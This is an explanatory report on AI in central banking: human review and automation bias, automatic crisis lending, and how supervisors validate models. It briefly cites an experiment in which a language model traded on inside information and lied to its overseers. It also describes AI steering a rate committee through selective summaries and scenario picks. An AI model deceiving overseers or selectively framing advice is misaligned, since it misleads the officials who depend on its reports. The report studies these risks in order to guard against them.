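This reason depends on people performing better than models, so it would weaken as models improve. In ordinary times, people now barely outperform models at some forecasting tasks. A machine learning model at the Czech National Bank forecast quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). It is harder to establish who performs better in crises. If a model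 made the right call in 90 per cent of crises and officials in 70 per cent, it would take roughly 60 independent crises for each to show the difference reliably. Officials may therefore have to decide whether to trust a model in a crisis long before they have proof.

People also know things that a model doesn't. Suppose a bank's main shareholder has told the head of supervision over the phone that new capital will arrive on Monday. A model that has only the bank's accounts recommends closing it on Friday, and a more capable model with the same accounts would probably do so too. It would help if officials wrote down more of what they hear and gave the notes to the model, although some callers would then say less. Some of the information needed in a severe crisis doesn't exist beforehand. Danielsson points out in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* that practical objectives emerge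 only as authorities, courts, firms and politicians negotiate, and that much of what they know is implicit.

Only political leaders have a mandate to change the law or redistribute wealth in a crisis, so Danielsson calls it "neither democratically acceptable nor prudent" to let AI decide how to resolve one. Even a model that predicted exactly who would lose under each rescue plan would have no authority to choose a plan. This is a reason for people to authorise the decision, but they can do so in advance. A legislature can pass a rule and let software apply it, as already happens with taxes.

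The last reason is that someone has to be available for questioning. A bank can ask why its supervisor wants more capital, and a parliament can summon a governor. Better models may come with better explanations of their outputs, and Machado wants a tool's reasoning to be available even when the tool only drafts a paragraph of a letter. However, a governor can lose a job or a reputation over a bad answer, while Danielsson and Uthemann note that the rewards and punishments that work on people do not work on AI. Higher accuracy would make such questioning rarer, but it would still be necessary.

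This reason assumes that the official understood the decision. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) asks who remains accountable if AI increasingly shapes the information behind monetary policy. A governor who approved a recommendation without knowing its basis can't explain it, even though they can take the blame.

### Could human approval make a crisis worse?

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a financial shock could spread too fast for human review. People are "in the loop" if they approve each action before it happens, and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene. Both arrangements need time, and banks that use AI to manage their cash may all react to a shock within minutes.

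A bank under stress has to choose between staying in the market and running. Suppose it can sell its risky assets now for 95. If it waits, they will be worth 100 if the panic passes and 70 if there is a crisis. With a crisis probability of p, selling is better when

95 > 100 − 30p

which means when p is above one in six. Each bank that sells pushes prices down and makes a crisis more likely for the rest. Now suppose the central bank has promised to lend automatically once market indicators cross a threshold, so that a bank that waits can expect 90 even in a crisis. Selling then pays only if p is above one-half, and fewer banks start to run. If the loans instead need approval from a committee that meets the next morning, and the selling takes an hour, the offer comes too late to change anyone's choice.

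That is the argument for the automatic lending that Danielsson and Uthemann propose. The central bank could lend cash or securities to banks, and perhaps to large non-bank investment firms. To limit reckless borrowing, it would lend less than the collateral is worth.

They also propose linking the authorities' AI directly to the banks' AI. The authority's system could query each bank's system about how it would react to a shock, without seeing the bank's data. Suppose it queries ten banks' systems about a 5 per cent fall in bond prices and finds that two banks would sell, deepening the fall to 7 per cent. Five would sell at 7 per cent, deepening the fall to 12 per cent, and all ten would sell at 12 per cent. The authority would learn that a modest fall could set off a general sell-off, and it could test whether an offer of loans would stop the first two banks from selling.

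The answers may not be reliable, though. A bank has an interest in appearing calm, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect private AI to find ways around the rules. They cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model, told to maximise profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Machado warns of "AI assessing AI" while the underlying risks stay hidden. He would have supervisors sample raw data, compare what banks write with independent indicators, and question anything that looks too neat. An authority using the links could also compare a system's answers with what the bank did the last time prices fell.

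Automatic lending also has a false alarm problem. A trigger that misfires on one trading day in a thousand would do so about once every four years. If a systemic crisis happens once every 43 years, that is about 11 false activations for each real crisis. A false activation may cost little if the loans are backed by good collateral, but banks could come to rely on the support and keep less cash of their own.

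Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a more ambitious facility, in which the central bank's own AI would test several interventions and carry out the best one, either automatically or with a person on the loop. This design is hard to reconcile with Danielsson's view that crisis resolution needs political authority, because different interventions could favour different groups and the person might have only minutes to object. Even a simple facility can shift losses to the public if a borrower is insolvent and its collateral falls in value. A cap on total lending and an expiry after two days would let software handle the first hours and leave the decision about who bears the losses to people with the authority to make it.

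How urgent this is depends on how fast a future run would be. Danielsson and Uthemann have no data from an AI-driven crisis and reason from banks' incentives instead. A central bank already testing AI for market monitoring told OMFIF it had a similar fear, that liquidity could disappear in minutes instead of days.

### Do people improve forecasts?

Central bankers have adjusted forecasts by hand for decades, so there is evidence on whether their judgement helps. In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Christina and David Romer (2008) compared the Fed staff's forecasts with those that FOMC members made twice a year. The members had the staff forecast when they made their own. For inflation and unemployment, the best combination of the two forecasts put a weight of essentially one on the staff's and essentially zero on the committee's, which suggests that the members' changes added essentially no useful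 information. The results for output growth were less clear.

This result is discouraging, and it comes close to a test of human review because the members could accept or reject the staff forecast. The Romers also found that differences between the staff's and members' forecasts helped predict unusual moves in the interest rate, which suggests that members acted on their changes. But the staff forecast already contained a lot of human judgement, so the result doesn't show that people add nothing to a model.

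*Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) compared professional forecasts of UK growth and inflation with those of statistical models. Judgement about the central forecast tended to help at short horizons and when uncertainty was high. Judgement about whether the risks lay more on one side mostly made the forecasts worse. The benefit when uncertainty was high gives some support to the idea that people are most useful in unusual times. Similarly, O'Keeffe and Petrova's nowcast became much more accurate when they adjusted it for the import surge of early 2025, although this case covers a single quarter.

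*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies. Large manual adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. People probably make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when a number feels slightly wrong. Central bank staff may behave differently, but requiring a written reason for every adjustment would discourage small changes based only on a feeling, and would take little extra work.

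### Do people notice when AI is wrong?

People who review an AI system's suggestions often miss its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten images with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more, including 12 for which the researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

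| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. One task combined a spreadsheet with interview notes and was designed so that GPT-4 would tend to reach the wrong conclusion. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. Current models might well solve that case, but the result still matters because reviewers have to catch whatever errors a model still makes, and a better model's errors may be harder to notice.

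None of these experiments included central bank staff. Economists and bank examiners may be more sceptical than consultants, and they usually have more time for each decision than a radiologist has for one image. But they seldom find out quickly whether they were right, so they have fewer chances to learn when to distrust a tool.

Review can make results worse. Suppose AI classifies 100 loan files and gets 90 right. If examiners reviewing them had the same success rates as the very experienced radiologists, they would classify about 74 of those 90 correctly and about 5 of the other 10, so the total would fall from 90 to 79. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better where people alone were more accurate than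 the AI and worse where the AI was more accurate. An authority that keeps human review purely for accuracy should therefore expect it to help less as models improve. It would need to limit review to cases where people have information the AI lacks, or justify it by legitimacy and the need for someone who can be questioned.

### Steering a committee that keeps every vote

Danielsson expects AI to become "highly influential by stealth", even where rules forbid it from making important decisions, because it will shape the advice that senior officials receive. AI can influence officials in this way without making any false statements.

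Suppose analysts have notes from interviews with 40 firms. Thirty small firms plan to keep their prices unchanged. Ten large ones, which account for 70 per cent of sales, plan to raise theirs by 5 per cent. An AI summary reads "most contacts plan no price increases". Anyone who checked that against the notes would confirm it. But the average planned increase, weighted by sales, is 3.5 per cent, which a committee worried about inflation would want to know.

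The choice of scenarios can have a larger effect. In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's MPC, argues that the central forecast will remain a core part of the committee's work even though recent scenarios show how uncertain the outlook is. In the invented example below, staff have run a central forecast and four alternatives, but the meeting has time for only three of the five.

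| Scenario | Inflation in two years if the rate stays unchanged | Pack A | Pack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 2.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Oil prices fall | 1.9% | Yes | No |
| Exports weaken | 1.7% | Yes | No |
| Wages accelerate | 3.4% | No | Yes |
| New tariffs | 3.1% | No | Yes |
| Average of those shown | | 1.97% | 2.93% |

Suppose the member with the deciding vote wants to raise the rate if average inflation across the scenarios is above 2.5 per cent. Every figure in both packs is correct, but the committee leaves the rate unchanged with Pack A and raises it with Pack B. The average of all five scenarios is 2.48 per cent, so a committee that saw them all would have left the rate unchanged.

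Human staff can be just as selective when they choose scenarios, but they run only a few, and a committee member can ask them what else they considered. Cook describes Fed prototypes for financial stability work that select, run and analyse far more scenarios than people could in a reasonable time. If such a system ran 300 scenarios and reported only three, the selection would matter much more and be harder to question. Committee members could protect themselves by deciding which kinds of scenario they want before anyone sees the results, and by asking for a list of the scenarios left out.

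Cook says the most promising prototypes build in checks. Several agents confer before reaching a consensus, the system forces them to consider contrary views, and researchers can cross-check the result. The researchers' check is probably the most valuable, because debate didn't improve forecasts in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated FOMC, and agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same things.

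A shared tool can also reduce disagreement among people. Waller says the Fed wants to keep monetary policy and economic research decentralised, but all Reserve Bank employees now have the same general-purpose AI platform. If the twelve research departments that brief the Reserve Bank presidents used it to summarise similar material, all twelve briefings could leave out similar points.

### What makes review real

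Reviewers need enough time. Suppose AI produces 1,000 assessments a week, and five examiners can each spend 30 hours checking them. That leaves nine minutes per assessment, enough to open a cited document but not to search the bank's other files. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the five can do 200 a week. The authority would learn more from 200 proper checks, some on the riskiest cases and some chosen at random, than from 1,000 cursory ones. Commercial firms already have this problem. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England the model is failing as AI spreads through their core processes.

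Reviewers also need the skill to do the task themselves. Machado calls deskilling a real risk, because people who routinely accept AI output may lose the ability to challenge it. The ECB responds by training staff and encouraging them to challenge one another. Regular practice would also help. Examiners could, for example, assess one file in ten without AI. Senior officials need some of the same knowledge. Gabriel Makhlouf, governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, said that commercial banks' directors need the expertise to assess AI's limits, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026). Members of a rate-setting committee need that expertise just as much.

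Performance goals can discourage staff from checking AI's work. Waller says that "AI use is not optional" at the Reserve Banks, which are building basic AI literacy and use into employees' performance goals. This will probably spread useful tools faster. But if managers count how often staff use AI and not how often they catch its mistakes, an employee who spends a morning showing that an AI summary is wrong will look less productive than one who forwards it unchecked.

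Reviewers need access to the inputs because someone who sees only the output can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. Machado wants the evidence to be "just one click away". To catch omissions, reviewers also have to read some of the original documents, ideally before they see the summary. They could write down their own view first, so that the AI's answer doesn't influence it. The Bank of England's principles call for testing how AI tools affect human decision-making, including under stressed conditions. Such a test could compare staff who see the AI's answer first with staff who see it only after giving their own.

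Finally, the authority should record what reviewers reject and why, which also helps outsiders scrutinise the system. A low rejection rate could mean the model is excellent or nobody is really checking. To find out which, a second team can recheck a random sample of the AI's original outputs. If it finds errors in 5 per cent of them and reviewers reject only 1 per cent, the reviewers are catching at most a fifth of the errors. Managers can also plant known mistakes, as the mammography researchers did, and count how many reviewers find. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors in the first month and 6 of 20 a year later, they have come to trust the tool too much, even if it has improved.

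## What do BIS, Fed and ECB documents require of model validation?

Most written standards for model validation apply to commercial banks, not to the authorities that supervise them. In validation, people independent of a model's builders check that it is sound and fit for its stated use. The Fed and the ECB have published expectations for banks' models, while the BIS offers central banks non-binding advice. The Fed has also adopted written principles for validating the models in its bank stress tests, the clearest case of an authority applying a similar standard to itself. All of these documents describe how to check a model, but none sets a threshold that a model must meet to pass.

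### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

In April 2011 the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance became known by its Fed reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

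The guidance divided validation into three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts how many of its 10,000 mortgage borrowers will default. In the first part, validators judge whether the model's concept is sound by asking why each input should predict default and whether the builders tested other designs. In the second, ongoing monitoring, they check that the model still suits its use, for example if it was trained only on data about employees and the bank starts lending to self-employed people. In the third, outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 200 defaults and 320 borrowers defaulted, validators have to find out whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual.

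The agencies also asked for "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who can get a model changed. They said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model on time, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer their reports.

SR 11-7 was guidance, but examiners long treated it as legally binding, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Many in the industry considered it too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places.

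### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and effective challenge, but gives banks much more freedom. It contains no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

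The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may also need it if it relies heavily on complex models. The earlier guidance applied to banks of every size, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners and a 1997 guide to credit scoring models, according to an OCC notice.

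Several of the changes affect machine learning directly. For some models, the agencies accept that using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than assessing the theory behind it. This helps with a random forest, whose several hundred trees aren't based on a theory in the way an economic model is. Validators can instead check which inputs matter and whether a simpler model does equally well.

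The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. For example, a bank's fixed rule for flagging repeated cash deposits just below the reporting limit is no longer a model, even if it wrongly flags many customers, but a machine learning system that does the same job is.

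Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model sooner if it tells users about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on its use. The agencies consider how rigorous a validation is more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. That is sensible for a bank with five modellers, but in a large bank it could weaken independence, because a validator who reports to the head of modelling may find it hard to reject that person's model. The agencies still ask for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but leave each bank to decide what is sufficient.

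SR 26-2 also states that an accurate model can carry high risk if people use it for the wrong purpose, and that models can fail together because they share data, assumptions or methods. Both ideas are useful well beyond commercial banks. For example, a central bank might validate and approve its nowcast, inflation forecast and stress test separately, although all three rely on the same faulty house price index.

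Banks often buy models from outside companies that won't disclose the code or the training data. The vendor section of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to SR 26-2, says banks should still validate these models. A bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, then compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If it adapts the model for its own business, it should document and justify the changes.

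Examiners could previously criticize a bank for a missing validation before anything went wrong. Now they have to show that the missing validation is an unsafe practice or violates a law, which is easiest to prove after a loss. The change also lets banks spend less time documenting models that hardly matter. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many banks will validate important models thoroughly without being made to, and there is no evidence on that yet.

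### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 covers machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank uses a random forest to score loan applications and a language model to summarise each applicant's business plan. The guidance covers only the random forest, even if loan officers rely on both equally. The agencies tell the bank to choose suitable controls for the language model under its general risk management.

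In April the agencies promised to ask the public about model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to OCC (2026). They had not done so by mid-June, as DefenseStorm (2026), a cyber security company, noted. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it doesn't appear to have come out since. Five federal agencies had already put similar questions to financial firms in March 2021, according to regreport.info's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021).

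Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that federal agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to tighten the rules.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, is the OCC's new name for what it used to call AI. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could depend on what happens if a system fails and how much it can do without a person, rather than on how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better test than the definition in SR 26-2, which would exclude the rule-based agent.

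The OCC's framework, like SR 26-2, sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework treats some principles of model validation as useful for generative AI, but takes into account systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Testing such systems raises its own technical problems.

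The OCC also disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the framework and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved the text. The framework itself covers only banks' use of AI.

### What the ECB expects of machine learning in banks' models

In the euro area, a large bank can ask the ECB for permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own models. EU law sets the conditions. For example, the bank must regularly compare actual default rates with its estimates, and people must review what a statistical model produces. The ECB's guide to internal models explains how the ECB interprets these rules. The guide isn't law, but a bank that ignores it may struggle to persuade the ECB to grant permission.

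The ECB added a section on machine learning when it revised its guide to internal models in July 2025. The ECB expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify their complexity. To check the second condition, validators have to build or obtain a simpler model for comparison.

A common measure compares models by the probability that they give a randomly chosen borrower who later defaults a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Suppose a logistic regression scores 0.80 and a neural network 0.81 on the same 10,000 borrowers, 200 of whom defaulted. With so few defaults, a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance, and the bank would struggle to justify using a model that its loan officers can't follow. If the network scored 0.88, the case for it would be much stronger. The ECB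 leaves it to the bank to show that the gain is large enough.

A bank needs the ECB's approval to use or materially change a model that determines its capital requirements, which gives the ECB more leverage than the US agencies have under SR 26-2. The ECB's guide covers only such models, so it does not apply to a bank's chatbot or to any model that the ECB runs itself.

### What BIS suggests to central banks

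The governance report that BIS published in January 2025 is written for central banks but doesn't bind them. It identifies no entirely new ways to manage AI risk and recommends adapting existing ones, in particular the "three lines of defence".

In this arrangement, the team that builds or uses a model is the first line. It tests the model's robustness, validates the training data and the results, looks for bias, and monitors data drift, meaning changes in the incoming data that can make a model less accurate. A risk department is the second line. It sets the method for assessing risks and challenges the first line's assessments. Internal auditors are the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs. The task force also wants controls identified before testing starts or a tool goes live.

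This division is better than a single validation team in one respect, because each line can catch what the one before it missed. However, the first line does most of the testing, and its members built the tool or want to use it. If the second line reads the test report but never runs the model, it can only challenge the model using evidence that the builders selected. A central bank could fix this by giving the second line its own copy of the data and the model.

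The task force suggests stricter controls for generative AI. Staff should treat outputs as drafts and have a subject expert review them. Even lower-risk uses should need extra validation and authorisation. Its examples of practices to prohibit include using such tools in critical processes before they are well calibrated, and publishing AI-generated documents without proper review because time is short. The proposed prohibition on rushed publication could matter a lot just before policy meetings, since central bankers often work to fixed deadlines.

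One control in the same list reads "Only use explicable AI outcomes". A central bank probably couldn't follow this literally, because nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a particular sentence. The control makes more sense as a rule about conclusions. An economist could then use a language model's claim that rents drove inflation if the published figures support it, even if nobody can explain how the model produced the claim.

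BIS takes a more relaxed view in its October 2025 report for G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. It accepts that accurate models are often harder to explain, and that this makes bias harder to detect. The report gives a few examples of testing but does not set out a procedure. In one, statisticians compared the results of isolation forests and other methods with outliers that people had identified by hand, to measure how well the methods found errors in large data sets.

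That test works well where experts can find the right answers, but it helps much less with financial crises, which are rare and differ from one another. For crises, BIS would combine early warning indicators with human expertise and economic reasoning. This is reasonable, but it leaves part of the problem unsolved, because expert judgement about rare crises is no easier to validate. SR 26-2 usefully suggests that where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its results with outcomes also tests that judgement.

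### How much explanation is enough?

In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, the part of BIS that trains supervisors, published *Managing explanations*, by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues. The paper argues that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only implicitly, and that complex AI models may be unable to meet those rules. Common techniques such as Shapley values can help, but their explanations may be inaccurate or unstable, meaning that a small change in the data produces a different explanation for almost the same output.

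They suggest that regulators openly recognise the trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank could use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank manages the remaining risk. For capital requirements, regulators could limit such models to certain types of risk or set a minimum requirement, known as a floor. Suppose a standard method requires 100 million of capital and a complex model requires 60 million. If the floor is 80 per cent of the standard result, the bank has to hold 80 million. An error in the complex model can then lower the requirement by at most 20 million from the standard result.

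Supervisors could apply the same idea to their own early warning models by letting a complex model add banks to the inspection list but not remove any that a simple formula flags. Errors in the complex model could then lead to unnecessary inspections, but not to missing a bank that the formula would have caught.

The paper is mainly about financial firms, for which a model's good performance can make up for a weak explanation. Good performance can't make up for a weak explanation when a supervisor has to give a bank reasons for an order, unless the order rests on examiners' findings rather than the model.

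| Document | Whose models it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011 to 2026) | US banks' | No, but examiners often treated it as if it were |
| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | US banks', mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | Generative AI and agents at banks the OCC supervises | No |
| ECB guide (July 2025) | Capital models at large euro area banks | No, but it interprets binding law |
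| BIS governance report (January 2025) | Central banks' own | No |
| BIS report to the G20 (October 2025) | Central banks' and supervisors' own | No |
| *Managing explanations* (September 2025) | Mainly financial firms' | No |

Only the two BIS reports are mainly about the authorities' own models, and they are also the least specific about how to test them.

### How the Fed validates its stress test models

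Each year the Fed estimates how the largest US banks would fare in an invented severe recession. Its models, most of which are not machine learning, estimate how losses on mortgages, credit cards and other assets would respond to higher unemployment or lower house prices. The results partly determine how much capital each bank must hold, through a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

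The ratios and dividends are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5 per cent. If a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.4 per cent, its buffer is 3.4 per cent. If the Fed's models overstate the fall by 0.3 percentage points, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has to hold $3 billion too much capital.

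In a 2019 policy statement, the Federal Reserve Board adopted structural independence, technical competence and stature as principles for validating these models. A unit of Fed staff independent of the modellers reviews the models, with advice from a council of outside academics. The principles closely match the conditions for effective challenge in SR 11-7, so on paper the Fed adopted for its own models much of what it asked of banks.

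The Fed has not always met that standard. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the Fed had applied its principles to individual stress test models but not to the system that combines them. Errors that look small in individual models can add up when the models are combined. If ten models each understate losses by $1 billion for the same reason, such as an assumption that house prices recover quickly, the combined estimate is $10 billion too low.

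However well validation is organised, nobody can compare the projected losses with actual ones, because the invented recession never happens exactly as written. Validators can enter the economic conditions of 2007 to 2009 into the models and check whether they reproduce the losses from that period. But the modellers probably used the same losses to build the models, so a good match is weak evidence that the models will project losses accurately in the next recession.

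Since 2025 the Fed has moved to open its models to outside challenge. Banking groups sued it in December 2024, arguing that it should have sought public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Board published detailed descriptions of the models for comment and proposed to seek comment on material changes before implementing them. Governor Michael Barr opposed the plan, partly because banks could game models they know.

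The case for publishing the models is strong, because they affect billions of dollars of capital and an outsider may notice a mistake that a small internal team has overlooked for years. But the people with the most reason to read hundreds of pages of equations work for the banks, and they have no reason to report errors in the banks' favour. Suppose the models overstate losses by $1 billion on each of five types of loan and understate them by $1 billion on each of five others, so that the total is right. If banks report the first five errors and the Fed corrects only those, the total will be $5 billion too low. Internal validators would therefore need to search hardest for errors that favour the banks.

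### What the ECB and the Bank of England do

In euro area stress tests, by contrast, banks project their own losses using a common scenario and method, and the ECB uses its models to challenge the results. A bank whose projection looks too optimistic must change or justify it. Banks with better information can show where the ECB's models are wrong, so the models face some challenge in every test. As in the United States, though, banks have little reason to point out errors that help them.

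ECB staff have published analyses of errors in their own inflation forecasts, including the large errors of 2021 and 2022. This is outcomes analysis in the sense of SR 26-2, but the institution that made the forecasts also does the analysis.

The Bank of England once went further and asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting after inflation had risen far above its forecasts. In April 2024 he reported that some key software was out of date and that the Bank's main economic model had significant shortcomings. Bernanke clearly had the competence, independence and stature that validation needs. But a single review can't replace routine checks, and these problems had built up over years. The Bank has had written principles for commercial banks since 2024, which include independent validation but don't apply to its own forecasts.

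Both central banks appear to publish less than the Fed about who checks a model before staff rely on it. They may check models internally, but outsiders can't easily judge how thorough those checks are.

### Validating one early warning model

Suppose analysts at a central bank build a random forest that uses 30 figures from the reports banks file to estimate the probability that a bank will get into trouble within two years. A separate team has to validate it. The table shows how far the published documents would guide that team if the central bank chose to follow them all.

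| Step | What the documents ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A clear statement of the intended use | Which later uses need a new validation |
| Data | A check of quality and relevance | Whether to test on figures as first reported |
| Concept | Documented choices, with interpretability measures or a benchmark where theory is impractical | Which benchmark to use, and how large a gain justifies complexity |
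| Outcomes | A comparison with real events, including later periods | Acceptable error rates, and how many cases are enough |
| Explanation | Models that are adequately explainable | How stable an explanation has to be |
| Challenge | Expertise, independence and influence | Who decides when builders and validators disagree |
| Monitoring | Checks for data drift and worse performance | What to measure, and when to act |

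The analysts write that the model's purpose is to help choose banks for inspection. If another department later wanted to use the same scores to set deposit insurance fees, the validators would have to test the model again, because a small error in the probability would cost a bank money directly, without an examiner looking at it first.

The analysts trained the model on 60 troubled banks, 48 of which got into trouble between 2009 and 2013. To check the data, the validators trace the figures back to the original filings and find that several banks had revised their reported bad loans upwards after failing. The model therefore learned from figures that no supervisor had at the time. The analysts replace them with the figures as first reported, and the model's test results become worse but more believable.

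**Concept.** To see how the forest uses each input, the validators change one figure at a time. They raise a bank's spare capital from two percentage points to four and expect its estimated risk to fall, but for some banks it rises. Supervisors had forced weak banks to raise capital, so in the training data a sudden increase was often a sign of trouble. The pattern is real, but it would make a healthy bank that raises capital voluntarily look risky. The analysts add a column that records whether a supervisor ordered the increase.

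To test outcomes, the validators retrain the model on data up to 2022, score 1,000 banks and check what happened to them over the following two years. They use a threshold of 4.8 per cent, which suits a supervisor who considers a missed failure 20 times as bad as a needless inspection.

| Estimated probability of trouble | Banks | Expected to get into trouble | Got into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
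| Below 1% | 700 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% to 4.8% | 200 | 5 | 2 |
| Above 4.8% | 100 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 22 | 12 |

The model flagged 9 of the 12 troubled banks, or 75 per cent. With so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent. A simple formula based on bad loans and spare capital, set to flag the same number of banks, found eight. One extra bank is weak evidence that the model is better than the formula. A validator who applied the ECB's test for commercial banks might well decide that the model's performance doesn't justify its complexity.

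The model also predicted almost twice as many troubled banks as there were. If banks got into trouble independently of each other, a gap this large would have only about a 2 per cent chance of arising by luck. The real chance is higher because recessions hit many banks at once. Most of the training cases came from a crisis and the test years were calm, so the model might overestimate the risk or might be right on average over a full cycle. The validators can't tell which from two years of data. Lowering all the probabilities to match the calm years would make the model fit those years but underestimate the number of troubled banks in a crisis.

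Examiners want to know why the model flagged a bank. The validators retrain the model 100 times, leaving out a random tenth of the data each time, and record the most important reason for flagging one particular bank. The top reason is bad loans in 55 runs and short-term funding in the other 45, so telling the examiner only about bad loans would be misleading. The validators recommend showing both reasons and treating them as places to start looking.

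The validators recommend using the model alongside the simple formula for one year and inspecting banks that either one ranks highly. The analysts want to drop the formula because it flags some banks they consider safe. Under SR 26-2, effective challenge requires people with enough standing to bring about changes. The validators lack that standing if the head of supervision can overrule them without giving reasons.

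**Monitoring.** A year later, the validators check whether the incoming data still resemble the training data. BIS recommends monitoring data drift but doesn't prescribe a measure. Lenders often use the population stability index:

index = Σ (share now − share in training) × ln(share now / share in training)

The sum runs over groups of banks, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 70 per cent of banks in the training data had bad loans below 3 per cent, 20 per cent had between 3 and 6 per cent, and 10 per cent had more. The shares are now 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The three groups add 0.07, 0.04 and 0.07, so the index is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a minor change and anything above 0.25 a major one, so this result is worth investigating. It shows that the banks have changed, but the model may still be as accurate as before.

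Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder for a supervisor than for a lender, because when a supervisor's intervention saves a flagged bank, the correct flag looks like a false alarm. SR 26-2 has no advice on this. One solution is to judge the model by what examiners find instead of by which banks fail. If examiners find serious problems at 20 of 100 flagged banks and at 2 of 100 unflagged banks chosen at random, the model is helping to direct inspections, even if none of the 200 banks ever fails.

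## Can a language model be validated for central bank work?

A central bank can validate a language model for one narrow task, such as summarising inspection reports, if it tests the model on its own documents and repeats the test whenever the model changes. It can't validate the model for everything staff might ask of it. Tests on past economic data are especially unreliable, because a model whose training text describes the 2008 crisis can appear to forecast it.

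### Why the usual checks are harder

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but the parts of validation it describes are still a sensible place to start. Each of them is difficult to apply to language models.

To assess a model's concept, validators normally start with the data behind it. Suppliers of the leading language models rarely disclose their training data, and even the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, can be uncertain. *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed paper (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), points out that OpenAI gave a cutoff of April 2023 when it announced GPT-4 Turbo but gives December 2023 in its documentation. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the training text of OLMo-2, one of the few models whose text is open to search. The Fed documents in it stop in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

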